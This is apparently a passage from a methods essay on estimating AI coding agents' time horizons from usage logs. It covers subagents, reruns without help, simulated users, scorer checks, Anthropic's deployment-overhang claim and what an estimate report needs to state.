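The estimate depends on why users split the jobs. Suppose users finish 100 eight-hour jobs in pieces. They split 40 after the agent failed at the whole job, and 60 out of habit or for review. If the agent had attempted all 100 alone, it would have completed between 0 and 60, so we can't tell whether its horizon is shorter or longer than eight hours.

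### When the agent divides the work itself

If an agent splits a job among subagents, checks their results and retries the subtasks that failed, no human has helped it. The job therefore counts as one unaided attempt, with the human task time of the entire job.

Suppose the two-hour agent divides the eight-hour job into one-hour pieces itself. If it catches and repeats 80% of the failed pieces, and any failure it misses ruins the job, it completes the job 53% of the time instead of 6%, and its horizon rises to almost nine hours. The log might contain the same 11 or so short runs as when the user did the checking, but here the long horizon is correct because the agent did the checking.

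Counting subagents as separate runs would hide this. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) found that agents created an average of 6.7 subagents on easy tasks and 15.8 on hard ones. On the hard tasks of LoopsBench, the benchmark with the longest tasks, Claude Code created about 134 per task, with about 25 active at the busiest point, while Codex typically had no more than about three active at once. Counting each subagent as a run would make Claude Code's work appear to break into smaller pieces as the tasks got harder.

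An agent that uses more subagents isn't necessarily more capable. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5's scores after two hours with subagents and after four hours without them. On both tasks, the better arrangement varied between pairs of runs. Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 never used subagents on those tasks, though they were allowed to.

Users can also tell the agent how to divide the work, for example by asking for one subagent to write the database code and another to write the tests. The log then looks much the same as if the agent had chosen the division, so the analyst has to read the user's request to tell who chose it.

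## Checking an estimate against tests without human help

All the estimates so far depend on assumptions about how the agent would have done without its users. An analyst can test those assumptions by having the agent retry a sample of tasks from the logs, from the same starting files and without help. If the estimate is right, the agent's success rate at each task length should match the rate the estimate predicts.

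In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, the horizon was anywhere from 1.2 to 3.5 hours, depending on how many questions and interruptions were really failures. With a constant hazard, these two horizons predict very different results:

| Human task time | Success if the horizon is 3.5 hours | Success if the horizon is 1.2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% | 55% |
| 2 hours | 67% | 30% |
| 4 hours | 45% | 9% |
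| 8 hours | 20% | 1% |

The agent should complete about 20 of 30 two-hour tasks in one case and about 9 in the other, and chance would rarely move either count by more than five. Estimating a horizon between the two takes more tasks. If the agent completed 47 out of 100, the horizon would be about 1.8 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.4 hours.

The sample also needs long tasks, because short ones give little information about the shape of the curve. The agent in the earlier example fails 10% of half-hour tasks. For one-hour tasks, a constant hazard predicts 81% success and a Weibull curve with $k=0.6$ predicts 85%, which are almost impossible to tell apart. For eight-hour tasks, the predictions are 19% and 57%.

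The analyst should choose the tasks to rerun at random within each range of lengths, include tasks that users abandoned, and give the agent the whole job where a user had split it into parts. Reruns don't correct errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. They also can't correct for users' choice of tasks, because they cover only tasks that users brought to the agent.

### Recreating the starting point

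For a fair rerun, the agent needs the files and software the user had at the start. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, developed a way to rebuild them. They collected about 20,000 sessions from an online coding service in June and July 2026 and identified 14,603 as coding work. From these they selected 300 that matched the overall mix of tasks and users, then narrowed the set to 129.

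A log shows only the files that the agent looked at. To rebuild the workspace, AI agents restore those files and recreate what is missing by inference or from public sources. They then repeat the session's tool calls in order, and a language model rates how closely each result matches the recorded one, from 0 to 1. Low ratings suggest missing files or software, which the agents repair before trying again. The average rating was 0.92, and human reviewers accepted 82.6% of the rebuilt workspaces. Some tasks still lacked essential files after human checks, so someone should examine failed reruns before attributing the failure to the agent.

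Shi and colleagues then had agents attempt the requests alone, and a language model graded the results on 11 criteria. In Claude Code, the average score ranged from 76.6 out of 100 for MiniMax-M3 to 92.4 for Fable 5. These scores measure quality, not the share of tasks completed. To check a horizon this way, an analyst would also need a pass mark and the time a human would take for each task.

The product used to run the model made a large difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 76.9 in Claude Code and 85.7 in OpenHands, an open-source alternative, so reruns should use the same product as the logged sessions. Agents also improved by 10 points on average after one round of written comments on their first attempts. In a comparison of five models, repeating the original request without comments helped less. A log that records only the final, accepted result can therefore make the agent look better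 than it would have been alone.

### How much to tell the agent

The analyst also has to decide what instructions to give the agent being tested. An agent that gets only the user's opening message may fail because it couldn't guess a requirement the user added later. But if it gets all the later messages, it also learns which mistakes to avoid. A reasonable compromise is to include the user's requirements and leave out corrections of the original agent's errors.

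*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. It used 75 tasks adapted from three existing benchmarks. In one version, the agent received full instructions at the start. In the other, a language model playing the user began with a vague request, inspected the agent's code and revealed the requirements gradually. The tasks don't come from real sessions, but the simulated user is modelled on a common type of user in SWE-chat, the terse expert who corrects details.

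Claude Opus 4.8 completed 51% of tasks with full instructions and 27% with the simulated user. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 48% to 25%. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, making the tasks 3.3 times as long would cause the same drop for Opus 4.8.

Users can make a task harder when they reveal what they want piece by piece. A time horizon estimated from their logs may therefore be too short for an agent that gets full instructions. But part of the drop in performance with simulated users comes from the simulation itself. When a language model labeled the failures, about 12% of its labels were for requirements the simulated user never mentioned. In a separate comparison, Opus 4.8 completed 29% of tasks with a more forthcoming simulated user and 23% with the terse one.

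### Recreating the user

Rerunning sessions with and without a simulated user could show how much the real user's help contributed. Resending the real user's old messages doesn't work, because the user may have been objecting to a mistake that the agent doesn't make in the rerun.

In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions. After each run, a simulated user replies only when the agent's progress calls for one of the real user's later requests or corrections. With this help, seven models passed between 40% (MiniMax-2.7) and 63% (Claude Opus 4.8) of tasks.

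The better models also needed less correction. Opus 4.8 averaged 1.38 corrections per task and MiniMax-2.7 averaged 2.17, with a hint counted as a fifth of a correction. Across the seven models, the correlation between corrections and success was −0.92. All the models worked with the same simulated user, so differences in trust or patience can't explain this. The result is therefore better evidence than ordinary logs that interventions fall as agents improve, although seven models is a small sample.

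When annotators had to pick the real user from a pair of conversations, they chose the simulated one 46% of the time, nearly as often as if they had guessed. But a convincing message can still come at the wrong moment. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested this by replaying 89 sessions with two versions of an agent, one told to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and the other told to avoid them. If the simulated user is realistic, the agent told to avoid those actions should complete more of the work with fewer messages.

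The careful agent won 66% of the comparisons that used Kim and colleagues' simulated user, but only 56% of those that used the simulated user from *SWE-Together*, a rate not reliably better than chance. In 96% of replays, the *SWE-Together* simulated user let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in. Comparing reruns with and without this simulated user would therefore tend to understate how much real users helped.

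### Checking the scorer

A strict scorer can make a correct horizon estimate look too long. Wu and colleagues graded the code from the original sessions the same way as the agents' work, and only 73 of 93 solutions (78%) passed. About 35% of the unmet goals concerned the process, such as explaining a change to the user, which finished code can't show. Others were unmet because of real flaws in the original work.

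Suppose an agent has a 3.5-hour horizon, but the scorer rejects 22% of its good results. Its measured success rate would then fall to 50% at 2.2 hours. An analyst can detect this by scoring solutions that people have already verified and reporting how many pass.

### What is lost when a session becomes a test

Fewer than 1% of the sessions that Wu and colleagues started with became tests. In *Trace2Eval*, 129 of the 300 selected candidates survived. The missing sessions differ from the rest in several ways:

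- Both projects exclude work that depends on private credentials or live services, such as repairing a website while customers are using it.
- *SWE-Together* requires a concrete outcome, such as a code change, so many abandoned sessions drop out. It also excludes sessions in which the user wrote most of the final code.
- *Trace2Eval* excludes trivial edits and favours tasks that it expects to separate good agents from bad ones. If that removes tasks that every agent can do, success rates will be too low.

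Even the sessions that survive are incomplete, because recordings don't show users editing files or running tests on their own, as Kim and colleagues point out. Their simulation also assumes that users were happy with anything they didn't object to.

Choosing sessions carefully can still preserve the mix of work. Bug fixing made up 14% of both the labelled coding requests in *Trace2Eval*'s traffic and its labelled candidates, compared with 67% of SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding benchmarks.

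An analyst can estimate the remaining bias by comparing the logged outcomes of tasks that became tests with those of other tasks of the same length. If users accepted 85% of the results for tasks that became tests and 65% for the others, the tests probably cover unusually easy work.

### Anthropic's claim of a deployment overhang

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that agents can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it called a "deployment overhang". Its evidence was that the longest Claude Code runs grew smoothly across model releases, and that its staff intervened less while success on their hardest tasks doubled.

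Anthropic also cited METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 alongside its own 42-minute figure for the longest runs. It warned that the two are "not directly comparable", but concluded that capability tests and its usage data "together" suggest that agents can handle more latitude than users give them. If we can't compare the figures, it is unclear what the tests add to this conclusion.

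METR's exact estimate was 289 minutes, so a conversion rate of about 7 (289 divided by 42) would close the gap entirely. Lower rates leave part of it:

| Human minutes per minute of run time | Human task time in a 42-minute run | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 minutes | 6.9-fold |
| 2 | 1.4 hours | 3.4-fold |
| 5 | 3.5 hours | 1.4-fold |
| 7 | 4.9 hours | None |

The very rough rates for METR's seven staff were between 2 and 5. Rates in that range would leave some gap, but nobody has measured the rate for Claude Code's longest runs. METR's estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the rate needed to close the gap could be anywhere from 2.6 to 29.

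Users may also want a success rate above 50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon at 80% success as 27 minutes of human work. At a conversion rate of 7, that work takes the agent about four minutes. Someone who needs 80% success has good reason to keep runs short, because a 42-minute run would be risky.

The fall in interventions could also have happened without an overhang. If the agent improved between August and December, staff could have been giving it the right amount of supervision in both months. In *SWE-Together*, the simulated user followed the same rules with each model, and the strongest model needed 36% fewer corrections than the weakest. Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell by a similar amount, 39%. The two counts include different things, but better models alone could plausibly produce a fall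 of that size.

Smooth growth in run length is somewhat better evidence that users have been using less than a model can do. If they get longer stretches of good work from an unchanged model, it must have been capable of them already. However, Anthropic's data mixes models and users, and the company says Claude Code itself improves daily. Some of the limits on run length also come from the agent, since on complex tasks Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it.

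*SWE-INTERACT* may offer the best support for an overhang, because the strongest agents completed about twice as many tasks when they got full instructions. Users who reveal requirements piece by piece could perhaps hand over much more work to the same models. But they would first have to take time to write full instructions, and they may not know all the requirements until they see a first version.

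An analyst could measure the overhang directly by rerunning jobs. In an earlier example, users split 60 eight-hour jobs out of habit or for review, without letting the agent try the whole job. The analyst could give the same model each whole job without help. If it completed 40 of them, users had been supervising it much more than necessary, but if it completed only five, they were mostly right to split the work.

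### Whether METR's reviews used this evidence

An outside reviewer with access to a company's logs could carry out this kind of test. METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence on AI research and development at least twice in 2026, but neither review is known to have used run lengths or intervention counts.

The May review examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In a summary of the review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. The public evidence METR lists consists of Anthropic's own reports, early results on the MirrorCode test, general impressions of the model and METR's time horizons.

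METR had much more internal data for its November assessment. The list that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes benchmark scores, staff surveys, lines of code, spending on running agents and about 15 interviews. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also mentioned benchmark scores and interviews, along with estimates of progress, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Run lengths and interventions aren't on the list thezvi quotes, but that list is a summary and Anthropic redacted the detailed version, so METR may have seen usage logs. It hasn't published a check of the overhang against them.

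### What to report with an estimate

A usage-based horizon means little without the choices behind it. The example column below extends the invented log of 1,000 runs.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | What starts and ends a run, what counts as an intervention, and the model, product version and dates | A question ends a run; approvals don't count as interventions |
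| Conversion | Who or what estimated human task time, for what kind of worker, and how accurately | A language model estimated times for a skilled newcomer; on 50 tasks that people also timed, it was typically off by a factor of 1.8 |
| Endings | How many runs ended in each way, which endings count as failures, and how many accepted results somebody checked | 100 corrections, 120 questions, 80 interruptions and 700 accepted results; 4 of 50 checked results were wrong |
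| Users and tasks | The number of users, their experience and permission settings, the kinds of work, and what they kept from the agent | 180 users, none with more than 20 runs; auto-approve on in 35% of runs; mostly web development |
| Bounds | The horizon under the most lenient and strictest treatment of endings, and under a different curve | 1.0 to 2.2 hours with a constant hazard; longer if the hazard falls |
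| Reruns | How many tasks the analyst sampled and rebuilt, what instructions the agent got, and its success at each length | 100 of 160 sampled two-hour tasks rebuilt; the agent completed 47 with full requirements and no help |

The bounds in the example are lower than the original 1.2 to 3.5 hours because 4 errors in 50 checked results imply about 56 errors among all 700. The reruns give a horizon of about 1.8 hours, which is inside the new range. The 60 tasks that the analyst couldn't rebuild might have had a lower success rate, so the report should also include their success rate from the logs.
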